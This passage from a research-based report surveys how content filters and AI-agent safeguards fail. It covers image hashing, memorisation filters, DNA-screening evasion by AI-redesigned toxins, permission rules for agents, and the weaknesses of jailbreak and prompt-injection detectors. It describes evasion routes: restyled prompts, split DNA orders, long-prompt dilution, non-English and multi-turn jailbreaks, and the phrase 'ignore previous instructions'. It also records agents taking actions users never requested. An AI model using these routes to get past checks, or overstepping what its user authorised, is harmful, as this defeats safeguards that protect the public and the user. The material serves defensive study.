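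Even for simple copies, the miss rate depends on the edit. In a set of 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders, heavy JPEG compression made PhotoDNA miss only 1.3% of the copies at a distance of 150. Cropping nine rows and nine columns of pixels from the top left, just over 2% of the longer side, made it miss about 84%. The same crop made it miss only 13% of the everyday scenes, which were larger and so lost a smaller share of their area. Cropping shifts the rest of the image, so each of PhotoDNA's 36 squares covers a slightly different part of the picture. Mirroring and rotation cause similar problems, and Microsoft has released an update that handles them better.

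A company that wants to know its own error rates would therefore need to test with its own traffic, its own threshold and the real list. Outside researchers can't do this because they have no access to the abuse images and must use substitutes. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold such material to help with a test, but had received no positive answer when they submitted their paper.

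### Material that nobody has listed

In his testimony, Farid contrasted PhotoDNA's error rate with that of a Facebook classifier that could tell broccoli from marijuana with 91% accuracy. Classifiers have improved greatly since 2019, but the comparison was uneven even then, because the classifier had to classify previously unseen photographs, which PhotoDNA isn't designed to do.

A new image can match only if it resembles a listed one. Before the list can help, someone has to find the image, an analyst has to review it, and the organisation has to send its hash to the companies. A better hash function would not shorten any of these steps. On some services, most of the problem is material that is not on the list. Yubo, a social app, told the European Commission that in 2023 it suspended two accounts in the EU for sharing known abuse material and 938 for sharing new material.

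Image generators widen this gap because they can produce new pictures faster than analysts can review them. NCMEC received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Some offenders also feed a known image into a generator to make a variant. A small alteration may leave the hash within the threshold, but a new pose or background probably won't. For an AI company, hash matching is therefore more useful on uploads than on generated images, because a user may well upload a listed photograph, but a generator will rarely reproduce one closely enough to match.

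Services add classifiers to find new material, as did the investigators who searched the LAION-5B image set for abuse images. Wilde argues that the law should treat the two methods separately, because a tester can check list matching against the list but has no correct answers to check a classifier against when nobody has identified the images. Wilde seems right that this is difficult, but calling it unsolvable in principle seems too strong. Reviewers could look at a random sample of traffic and count what the classifier missed. At the rate Microsoft reported, though, they would have to look through a million private items to find about three abuse images.

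### Blocking copied text

Lists of text have a similar limit. Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, including copyrighted code and personal details. A developer can try to stop this by blocking any output that matches the training data word for word.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues examined this idea in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). Before the model added a word, their filter checked whether that word would complete a sequence of a set length that also occurred in the training data. If so, the model had to choose a different word. To make the check fast, the researchers stored the sequences in a *Bloom filter*, a compact structure that never overlooks a stored item but occasionally reports one that isn't there. No stored sequence could get through, so the filter had no misses by its own definition.

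The filter still failed to keep the training data private. When it ruled out the exact next word, the model often chose a close substitute and then continued the passage, so the reader received nearly the same text. Users could also get around the filter by asking for a change of style, for instance with a prompt in capital letters. Normalisation would undo the capitals, but not a changed word or a renamed variable in code.

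Somebody has to make the altered copy of a photograph, but here the language model itself made the altered copy, sometimes in response to the original prompt from a user who may not have been trying to evade anything. A looser filter that also blocked near copies would need a similarity threshold and would produce false alarms on stock phrases, standard licences and common ways of writing a short program.

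### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can order DNA from companies that make it to specification. To avoid supplying someone who wants to produce a toxin or a virus, many of these companies use software that compares each order with known dangerous sequences and flags any order that is similar enough. The companies use similarity as a proxy for what the DNA would do.

The substitution works well for natural sequences. DNA encodes proteins, which are chains of amino acids whose folded shape largely determines their function. But quite different chains can fold into similar shapes, and AI tools for protein design can propose such chains. A redesigned toxin might therefore keep its function without resembling the listed sequence.

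In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft tested this on the toxin ricin with the protein designer David Baker. According to The Tech (2025), they sent redesigned sequences to four DNA companies for screening, and virtually all the sequences passed. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that up to 100% of the ricin-like designs escaped detection. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, the researchers then spent ten months on a fix with the makers and users of the screening software, and distributed it to DNA companies worldwide before publishing.

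Wittmann, Horvitz and their colleagues published the full study, which covered about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, in *Science* in October 2025. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the software flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned versions. After the fix, it missed about 3% of the variants.

The failure before the fix and the remaining 3% don't directly measure danger, because the team worked entirely on computers and did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the designs would have worked. A redesigned toxin that passes the screen is useful to an attacker only if it is still harmful. Later laboratory work with harmless proteins suggested that the design tools tested may not be able to change a protein's sequence enough to escape the updated software while preserving its function.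 Attempts at misuse also seem to be very rare. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people had tried to produce malicious proteins, which implies that almost every flag on a real order is a false alarm.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four updated screening tools on short pieces of the redesigned sequences, because a buyer could try to split up an order. Two tools performed well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. The researchers concluded that the updated software is effective against the design tools in wide use, but would fail if future tools could create functional proteins that barely resemble known ones.

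Adding redesigned sequences to the list would not solve that problem, because far too many are possible. *Beyond sequence similarity*, a paper from May 2026, proposes screening for function directly. It argues that working proteins must obey physical and chemical constraints, which a model can learn, and that toxins are the easiest place to start. Such a screen would be a learned classifier and could flag a dangerous protein that resembles nothing on the list. However, its developers would first need enough examples of what makes a protein dangerous, and Wittmann and colleagues report that none of the early versions is ready for use.

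## Hand-written policies on accounts, actions and content

Word lists, image hashes and DNA screens are all used to check content. People also write rules about who is asking and what an AI agent may do, and engineers call all of these "policies". An *account rule* depends on facts about the user, such as how many requests an account has made in the past hour. An *action rule* restricts what an agent can do with its tools. A *content policy* describes in prose what content is acceptable. Software can apply account and action rules exactly as written, but a content policy requires interpretation, for which OpenAI and Anthropic now use language models.

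### Facts about the account

The simplest account rule is a rate limit. If a service allows only ten tries a day, the attacker in the earlier example, who had a 63% chance of success in 100 tries, has a chance of just under 10% a day. Ten accounts would restore the original odds, so the limit's strength depends on how hard it is to open another account, and verifying users' identity makes that harder.

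Such rules need facts that an attacker can't change. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a bulk discount for "Platinum" customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the language model can't alter, so injected text can't change it. The order quantity comes from the model and could be wrong. A valid token also doesn't prove that the account's owner is the one using it, so the people who hijacked accounts in Germany to post abuse images would have passed the same check.

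Sometimes the "fact" a rule checks is a classifier's output. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes a rule that compares a learned filter's score with a threshold. The comparison is exact, but any error in the score carries over into the decision.

### A payment rule, step by step

An agent can affect the outside world only through its tools, so checking each tool call can limit the damage when a model makes a mistake or is manipulated. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts each call and checks it against rules kept outside the agent's code. The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for permissions.

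Suppose a company lets an agent pay its bills. A slightly simplified Cedar rule might look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == "pay", resource)
when {
  principal.getTag("username") == "Dana" &&
  ["Northgate Water", "Ellis Catering"].contains(context.input.payee) &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

The rule permits a payment if the agent is working for Dana, the payee is on the list and the amount is below 500. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains how the gateway reaches a decision. If any "forbid" rule matches the call, the gateway denies it. Otherwise, it allows the call if at least one "permit" rule matches, and denies everything else. The order of the rules makes no difference. With only the rule above in force, the gateway would make these decisions:

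| Payment the agent requests for Dana | Decision |
|---|---|
| 120 to Northgate Water | Allow |
| 500 to Northgate Water | Deny |
| 20 to Eve Marsh | Deny |
| 450 to Ellis Catering, for the fifth time that day | Allow |
| 120 to Northgate Water, when Dana asked only for a summary of the bills | Allow |

The rule stops the gateway from making any payment of 500 or more, or any payment to someone off the list, so an injected instruction to pay Eve Marsh fails however the attacker words it. This guarantee holds only if the agent has no other way to pay. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe a similar system and warn that it can't check the agent's built-in tools when it runs as a separate proxy.

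AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a rule language that, unlike Cedar and Progent, allows any action that matches no rule. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. In one example, if the agent is about to transfer money to someone who isn't a verified family member, the software pauses and asks the user. If the rule writer forgets a case, the result is a miss in AgentSpec but a false alarm in Cedar or Progent. The false alarm is easier to discover, because a user whose legitimate payment fails will probably complain.

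### Running totals and intentions

The rule allowed the fifth payment of 450 because it checks each call separately. Cedar leaves out loops and stored state, which keeps its rules quick to run and easy to analyse. A daily budget needs a *stateful* rule, one that depends on what has already happened.

The application could look up the day's spending and pass it to the rule with each request, but Peng and Wu (2026) show in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* how this can fail. A team has spent 9 credits of a 10-credit daily budget when two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit. Both checks correctly find 9 credits spent and allow the transfer, so the team ends up at 11. Human approval adds to the risk, because other payments can use up the budget while a request waits. Peng and Wu's prototype prevents overspending by reserving the money or by checking the total again just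 before the payment.

State also allows tighter rules. *Sapien* (2026) considers an agent with the task "refund the person who sent me money last week". A plain list of allowed tools has to include the one that sends money, which leaves the agent free to pay anyone. A stateful rule can require the agent to look up the past week's transactions first, and then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount listed there.

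A running total wouldn't have stopped the payment Dana never requested. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) calls this an intent-tool mismatch, where the fixed rules allow a call that the user's current request doesn't. Shi and colleagues also say that Progent doesn't cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as tricking a shopping agent into favouring the attacker's product among valid options. Progent doesn't cover attacks on the text of the agent's answers either, because its rules apply only to tool calls.

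### How well action rules work in tests

Hand-written rules did well in the tests of AgentSpec, a language for writing such rules, although their writers knew what the tests contained. Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent risky instructions and developed rules to detect the programs it wrote. They report that the rules intercepted over 90% of the risky cases. The rules flagged 333 programs, 58 of which the researchers judged harmless on inspection. These results show that AgentSpec can express such rules, but not how many unforeseen risks a set of rules would catch.

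In a second test, with a robot agent, the rules stopped every hazardous task and lowered the success rate on safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. OpenAI's o1 model then wrote rules for the robot from examples. Its rules had 96% precision but only 71% recall.

Writing separate rules for every task by hand is impractical, so Progent also has a language model draft them. The model reads the user's request and lists the calls that the task needs. It can propose changes to the rules as the agent learns more. For example, the agent might read an email with the user's to-do list and find that it needs to post a summary on Slack, which the original rules didn't allow.

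Before a change takes effect, a program called an SMT solver checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones blocked. If so, someone has to approve the change. Otherwise, it applies automatically. An injected instruction might cause the drafting model to add permission to forward the inbox to a stranger, but the solver would detect the expansion and the user could refuse it.

Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of tests for indirect prompt injection, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another set, ASB. In these tests the software approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the improvement came from enforcing rules that a language model had written, not from the approval step. A different model might write worse rules. When a person reviewed the rules and each expansion, the share of successful attacks on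 AgentDojo fell to zero.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) assessed an earlier version of Progent and pointed out that hostile text in a tool's results could lead the system to loosen its own rules. The approval step addresses this weakness if the person approving pays attention.

### Rules that users write

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether ordinary users can write their own action rules. In the study, 113 participants without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected each action, and another relied on a model to review them. A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting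 something.

The group with standing rules had the lowest blocking rate for the seven unrequested actions, 20 percentage points below that of the group that reviewed everything and 14.5 points below the model's. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent acted. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

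Programmers' rules can be too loose as well. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some of these commands. It reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. A Python program can do almost anything a shell command can, so a rule that allows Python is broader than it may look.

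Asking the user each time is not a safe fallback either. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People did much better in Yan's study, where those who reviewed every action blocked slightly more than the model did. Fatigue may explain part of the difference, since Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, while Anthropic's testers rejected about 5% of the dangerous commands after 50 or more earlier prompts.

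Anthropic now combines rules with a learned classifier in Claude Code. "Deny" rules apply first, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules, and a broad "deny" overrides a more specific "allow", according to Anthropic's documentation. In auto mode, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those in the current project without further checks. The software sets aside users' overly broad "allow" rules and sends the remaining actions to a classifier.

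### Errors in the rules themselves

Because Cedar is so restricted, software can translate its rules into logic and search for mistakes. AWS gives the example of a discount rule with an exception for limited-edition products. An editor narrows the exception so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The new rule allows more orders, although the extra condition makes it look stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items, for example, was refused before and is now allowed. The software detects that the new rule is more permissive. It also detects conditions that can never hold, such as a customer being both Gold and Platinum.

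The analysis can't determine whether a consistent rule is the one its author wanted. An example in AWS's documentation requires refunds to be "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule below it says `amount < 500`, which denies a refund of exactly $500. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a paper on another rule system, makes the general point that such rules are a specification a computer can run and don't prove that the policy is complete.

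The software that applies the rules can have bugs too. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for agents. Twelve of them enforced their rules deterministically, but none came with a proof that the enforcement worked correctly. *Agenra* (2026), published after that survey, is a step toward such a proof. It checks each call with a core written in Lean, a language in which programmers can prove properties of their code.

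### Policies that a model reads

The classifier in Claude Code uses a language model to apply a written policy to the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The policy has more than twenty rules on what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, along with exceptions and instructions for judging whether the user authorised an action.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite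 the project's history. A programmer can write an exact rule against overwriting history, but not one that determines what a user meant by "clean up".

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, applies whatever content policy a developer gives it. An ordinary classifier, by contrast, learns only from labelled examples, even when a developer has generated those examples from a written "constitution". OpenAI developed the approach behind gpt-oss-safeguard for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding a model when its verdicts matched those of human experts.

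OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two released models with others. In the internal test, each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the expert labels for all of them. The other two columns give F1 scores on a moderation set that OpenAI published in 2022 and on ToxicChat, a public collection of messages to a chatbot.

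| Model | All policies correct | F1, 2022 set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

An accuracy of 46.3% understates how well the model judges individual policies, because one wrong label out of several makes the whole answer wrong. If errors were independent, a model would get this score by judging each policy correctly 92.6% of the time with ten policies, or 85.7% of the time with five. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown.

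The last row of the table is a useful comparison because the two 120b models received the same policies and content. The extra training raised the score by almost 14 points. A developer who edits a policy therefore has to test the result as they would a classifier.

The model's explanation of a verdict needs checking too. OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it received. OpenAI has also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Reading a policy for each item also takes a lot of computing. In some of OpenAI's launches, this kind of reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing.

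A model that reads text can also follow instructions in it, a mistake a word list can't make. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make its gpt-oss-safeguard models say "access granted" against their instructions. The larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. The test used the models as chatbots, which is not their intended use, so it doesn't measure how often instructions in a hostile post would lead to a wrong verdict.

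### Which policies can a filter enforce exactly?

Better models and clearer policies might reduce these errors, but for some policies no filter can avoid errors altogether. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) works out which policies these are. It treats a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and a *guard* as any program that blocks or passes each output. A guard is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a guard that blocks everything is sound and one that passes everything is permissive.

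Their main theorem concerns a model that could produce any finite text. An exact guard for such a model exists if and only if the policy is *decidable*, which means that some algorithm can determine, for every possible text, whether the policy forbids it. If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, because a programmer could correct a finite number of them with a list and obtain an exact guard. A sound guard for such a policy must therefore block infinitely many permitted texts.

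A ban on outputs that contain any phrase from a list is decidable, because a keyword-matching automaton can check any text in a single pass. But this check is exact only for that narrow policy. An operator may want to block all recipes for the fictional drug "ombi", and a recipe that calls it "those blue festival pills" will still pass if that phrase isn't on the list.

A ban on programs that would delete the user's files is undecidable. For any program P, someone can write a second program that simulates P harmlessly and deletes the files if P ever finishes. The ban forbids the second program exactly when P finishes. A guard that enforced the ban without error could therefore determine whether any given program eventually finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this.

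Checking the program's actions avoids the problem. Amer and colleagues define a *monitor* as a check that runs before each action and can stop the program. To enforce a ban on deleting files, a monitor only has to recognise a delete command when the program issues one, not predict whether it ever will. The payment rule can be exact for the same reason, because the gateway checks the payment itself rather than the text that led to it.

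For example, one of AgentSpec's rules looks for untrusted web addresses in a program's source code before the program runs, so a program that assembles the address as it runs might get past it. A check on the network connection would use the actual address. But if the harm lies in a message that the agent sends, the monitor still has to judge the message, which was the original difficulty.

The theorem leaves room for useful imperfect filters, because it counts possible texts without weighting them by how often they occur. Suppose a finite collection of texts covers 99.9% of what a model produces in ordinary use. A guard that passes only the permitted texts in that collection is sound, and it wrongly blocks a permitted text less than 0.1% of the time. Someone would have to label the collection correctly, though, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can do this for every collection.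 A low average error in ordinary use also gives little protection against an attacker who searches for the exceptions.

The theorem doesn't apply to a model whose answers have a maximum length. Such a model has a finite number of possible outputs, so a guard could in principle be exact by looking up each verdict in an enormous table. Undecidability therefore can't explain why gpt-oss-safeguard disagreed with OpenAI's experts on a finite set of test items.

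## Learned classifiers and how they fail

Those disagreements more likely arise because a learned classifier can misclassify content that its training examples don't represent.

### Training, scores and thresholds

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how far its scores are from the labels on the examples. The usual loss for a harmful text with score *p* is −ln *p*, and for a harmless text it is −ln(1 − *p*). In the toy spam filter described earlier, a spam message with a score of 0.62 has a loss of 0.48, and one with a score of 0.27 has a loss of 1.31. The message with the lower score would therefore cause a larger change to the weights.

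The training examples are a poor guide to choosing a threshold because the weights already fit them, so developers use a separate *validation set* for this choice and measure the final error on a test set. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gives an example from Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on the validation data:

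weighted error = (50 × false-alarm rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55

Suppose one threshold gives 0.3% false alarms and 10% misses, for a weighted error of 1.2%. A lower threshold gives 1% false alarms and 5% misses, for a weighted error of 1.4%. The higher threshold scores better, although it misses twice as many attacks. The researchers chose these weights because attacks are very rare in real traffic.

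A good threshold for one classifier may be useless for another, even if the two differ only in their random seed. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same prompt-injection detector with five different seeds, and the best threshold on the validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A developer who retrains a classifier therefore has to choose the threshold again.

### Encoders, language models and probes

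A *text encoder* is a fairly small neural network that reads a whole text and outputs a score. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a prompt-injection detector from DeBERTa, an openly available encoder. The detector took about 15 milliseconds to check a text.

Developers can also fine-tune a language model to write a safety label, as Meta did with Llama Guard 3. In Li and Liu's tests, Llama Guard 3 needed about 23 times as much computation as their encoder and took almost 0.8 seconds per text.

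A *probe* reads the activations of the model it protects. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the activations at each token (a word or part of a word) and averages the results. This takes very little extra computation because the main model has already computed the activations. The probe that Google DeepMind selected had a weighted test error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a classification prompt, but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. However, a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, and outsiders can't build one for a model they can use only through a company's service.

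### Attacks unlike the training examples

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a filter's developer used to build or test it and the data it processes in use. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of jailbreak defences, compared filters on nine kinds of attack and recorded how often each filter classified an attack as safe. They sorted the filters into "rule-based", "model-based" (smaller classifiers and statistical methods) and "LLM-based" designs. The table covers five filters protecting a small version of Llama 3. WildGuard and GuardReasoner checked only the prompt in these tests.

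| Filter | Design | Jailbreaks collected online | Prompts from an attacking model | Requests in Bengali | Attacks over several turns | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Rule-based | 26.1% | 17.0% | 57.5% | 89.3% | 49.0% |
| Prompt Guard | Model-based | 0.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 59.7% |
| Gradient Cuff | Model-based | 5.8% | 9.0% | 14.9% | 64.8% | 26.9% |
| WildGuard | LLM-based | 3.3% | 6.0% | 79.7% | 75.7% | 35.2% |
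| GuardReasoner | LLM-based | 0.9% | 7.0% | 34.9% | 74.0% | 28.0% |

Prompt Guard, a small encoder from Meta, caught all 1,000 jailbreaks collected online but none of the 315 harmful requests in Bengali. Language may be only part of the reason it missed them, because Meta built it to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections, not harmful topics in general.

SmoothLLM is a poor stand-in for a rule-based filter because it sends randomly misspelled copies of a prompt to the main model and looks for refusal phrases in the replies. The survey doesn't show how a keyword list would have done on the same prompts. On average, 30.3% of attacks produced harmful answers with SmoothLLM, compared with 23.7% without any filter.

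The survey also tested versions of some filters that read the model's answer. For these versions, it counts only harmful answers that got through, and the pass rates are much lower. WildGuard's fell from 79.7% to 3.5% on the Bengali requests, but Llama 3 gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of those requests without a filter. WildGuard reduced the number of harmful answers from about 14 to 11.

Memory use and delay varied within each design as well as between designs. SmoothLLM needed no extra graphics memory and Prompt Guard almost none, but another model-based filter needed more than several of the LLM-based ones. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, used the most memory and added some of the longest delays.

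### Test data that is too familiar

Developers often split the same collections of text into training and test sets, which hides distribution shift. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 collections to train probes that detect malicious prompts. In ordinary testing, a probe on Llama 3.1 had an AUC of 0.996. AUC is the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. When Fomin left a whole collection out of the training data and tested the probe on that collection, the AUC fell to 0.912.

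For users, such a drop can mean more false alarms. In tests on Enron company emails, all of them harmless, the probe flagged 0.8% when it had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it had trained on none. The two tests used different samples, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

The gap may exist because the probe learned to recognise which collection a prompt came from. Eleven collections were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so identifying one of them was enough to label its prompts correctly. Another classifier identified a prompt's collection from the model's activations with 96.6% accuracy. However, removing 14 features that looked like such shortcuts barely changed the AUC, and Fomin doesn't claim that they caused the gap. Seven standard remedies also failed to close it.

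Sometimes the shortcut is easy to find. In an early version of the test data for *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), the attacks were single sentences of about 20 words, while the harmless documents had about 120. A classifier could separate the two almost perfectly by length alone. The researchers fixed this by inserting the attacks into the middle of documents.

### Longer texts and newer jailbreaks

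Long prompts also caused trouble for the Gemini probes, which were trained only on short texts. A probe that averaged its token scores missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that each score +4, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. With 20 other tokens, the average is 1.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, about what it would be without the request.

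Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average solves this but causes false alarms, because a long text is more likely to contain a high score by chance. One such probe caught all the long attacks but also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. Training on long texts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

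Attackers' habits also change over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of chatbot prompts from 2023 and tested it on later ones. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining the detector each week on its own verdicts largely prevented this rise, but that works only if new jailbreaks are similar enough to old ones for the detector to recognise them. The researchers also assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector.

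### When a classifier behaves like a word list

Prompt injections often tell a model to "ignore previous instructions", so a classifier can reduce its training loss by reacting to the word "ignore" alone. Li and Liu built a test for this called NotInject. They found words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts, had a language model write 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, and checked the sentences by hand.

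| Detector | Flagged harmless sentences with trigger words | Flagged other harmless text | Caught attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

ProtectAI's detector is the clearest case of a trigger-word problem, because its false-alarm rate tripled when trigger words appeared. It flagged a question about whether to ignore a warning in code, and Li and Liu found that it gave very high weight to "ignore". Prompt Guard flagged most harmless text even without trigger words, so they can explain only part of its false alarms. Llama Guard 3 almost never raised a false alarm, but it missed most attacks.

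*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that a regular-expression filter wrongly flagged only three of the same 339 sentences, far fewer than most of these detectors did. A pattern can require a combination of words, which makes it narrower than a classifier that reacts to one of them. But the low false-alarm rate doesn't show how many attacks the filter would catch.

Li and Liu reduced the problem in their own detector by feeding it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens and retrained the detector from scratch. Its false-alarm rate on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and it caught slightly more attacks.

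Models trained to resist injections can pick up similar habits. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that inserting a single word such as "sudo" or "override" into harmless prompts raised false refusals by up to 50%, while random technical terms of similar length had no such effect. Position in the prompt also affected refusals. When the researchers put two harmless exam questions in one prompt, a version of Llama 3 trained to resist injections refused the first 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. The original model refused the second only 4% of the time. Injected instructions often come late in a prompt, so the trained model had apparently learned to treat whatever came last as an attack.

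Newer filters do better on NotInject. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard flagged none of the sentences with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three. Granite flagged 1.8% and 10.6%, respectively.

Good results on NotInject don't guarantee good results on real text, though. Shire and Kim collected harmless prompts about security from public sources, and a detector with an F1 above 0.98 in ordinary testing flagged about a third of them. Adding harmless examples with attack-like wording to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the researchers' own test sentences, but many remained on the public prompts. No threshold gave any of the detectors they trained both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 10% or less on the public prompts. Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult text, so these rates don't estimate how often the detectors would block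 ordinary users.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a more thorough version of the same remedy. Its developers paired harmful prompts with over 155,000 harmless counterparts on the same topics and in similar words, so that intent was the main difference between them. Since Shire and Kim's smaller remedy worked best on text like their added examples, HaloGuard also needs testing on harmless text that its developers didn't write.

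Some apparent false alarms are really disagreements about how a prompt should be labeled. *GLiGuard* (2026) finds that its classifier is too sensitive to words such as "charge" and "punish", but also that some of the prompts it flagged arguably should have been flagged.

### Looking for holes with a proof

Tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to check a whole region of harmful inputs at once. They trained three toxic-text classifiers based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

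Just before a classifier computes its score, it represents the text as a *vector*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Kezins and colleagues computed the vectors for 10,000 toxic prompts and defined the region as a box around them. They then asked whether every point in the box would score above the threshold. Any point that would not is a "safety hole", which the classifier would treat as harmless.

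The check is quick because it covers only the last step of the classifier, which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds a constant *b* and applies the logistic function. The lowest total in the box is always at a corner:

lowest total = Σ min(*wᵢlᵢ*, *wᵢuᵢ*) + *b*

Here *wᵢ* is a weight, and *lᵢ* and *uᵢ* are the lower and upper limits of the box for that number. Suppose two toxic prompts have the vectors (1, 3) and (3, 1), and the classifier adds the two numbers and subtracts 3. Both prompts have a total of 1 and a score of 0.73, so a threshold of 0.5 catches them. But the box also includes a safety hole at the corner (1, 1), where the total is −1 and the score is 0.27.

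Kezins and colleagues found holes in all three classifiers. The holes remained when the researchers rotated the boxes to fit more tightly and when they drew smaller boxes around clusters of prompts.

A hole may not match any text that someone could write. There are finitely many texts up to a given length but infinitely many points in a box, so almost all the points match no text. Kezins and colleagues had no way to turn a hole back into words. Even if a text did match a hole, it might be harmless. On new prompts, the box for GPT-2 contained 83 of 100 toxic prompts, but its precision of 56% implies that it also contained about 65 of 100 harmless ones, for which a low score would be correct.

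Some holes match real text, because each classifier scored some of the 10,000 toxic prompts far below its threshold. The classifiers' lowest scores ranged from 0.002 to 0.070, while their thresholds ranged from 0.37 to 0.80. One such prompt guarantees a hole in a box that contains all 10,000, so scoring the prompts would have revealed the problem without a proof. The Llama classifier had caught all 100 toxic prompts in an earlier test, but its true miss rate could still have been as high as about 3%.

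Finding no hole would be more informative, because it would guarantee that the classifier catches every text whose vector lies in the box, including texts nobody has tried. The guarantee wouldn't cover a disguised request whose vector falls outside the box.

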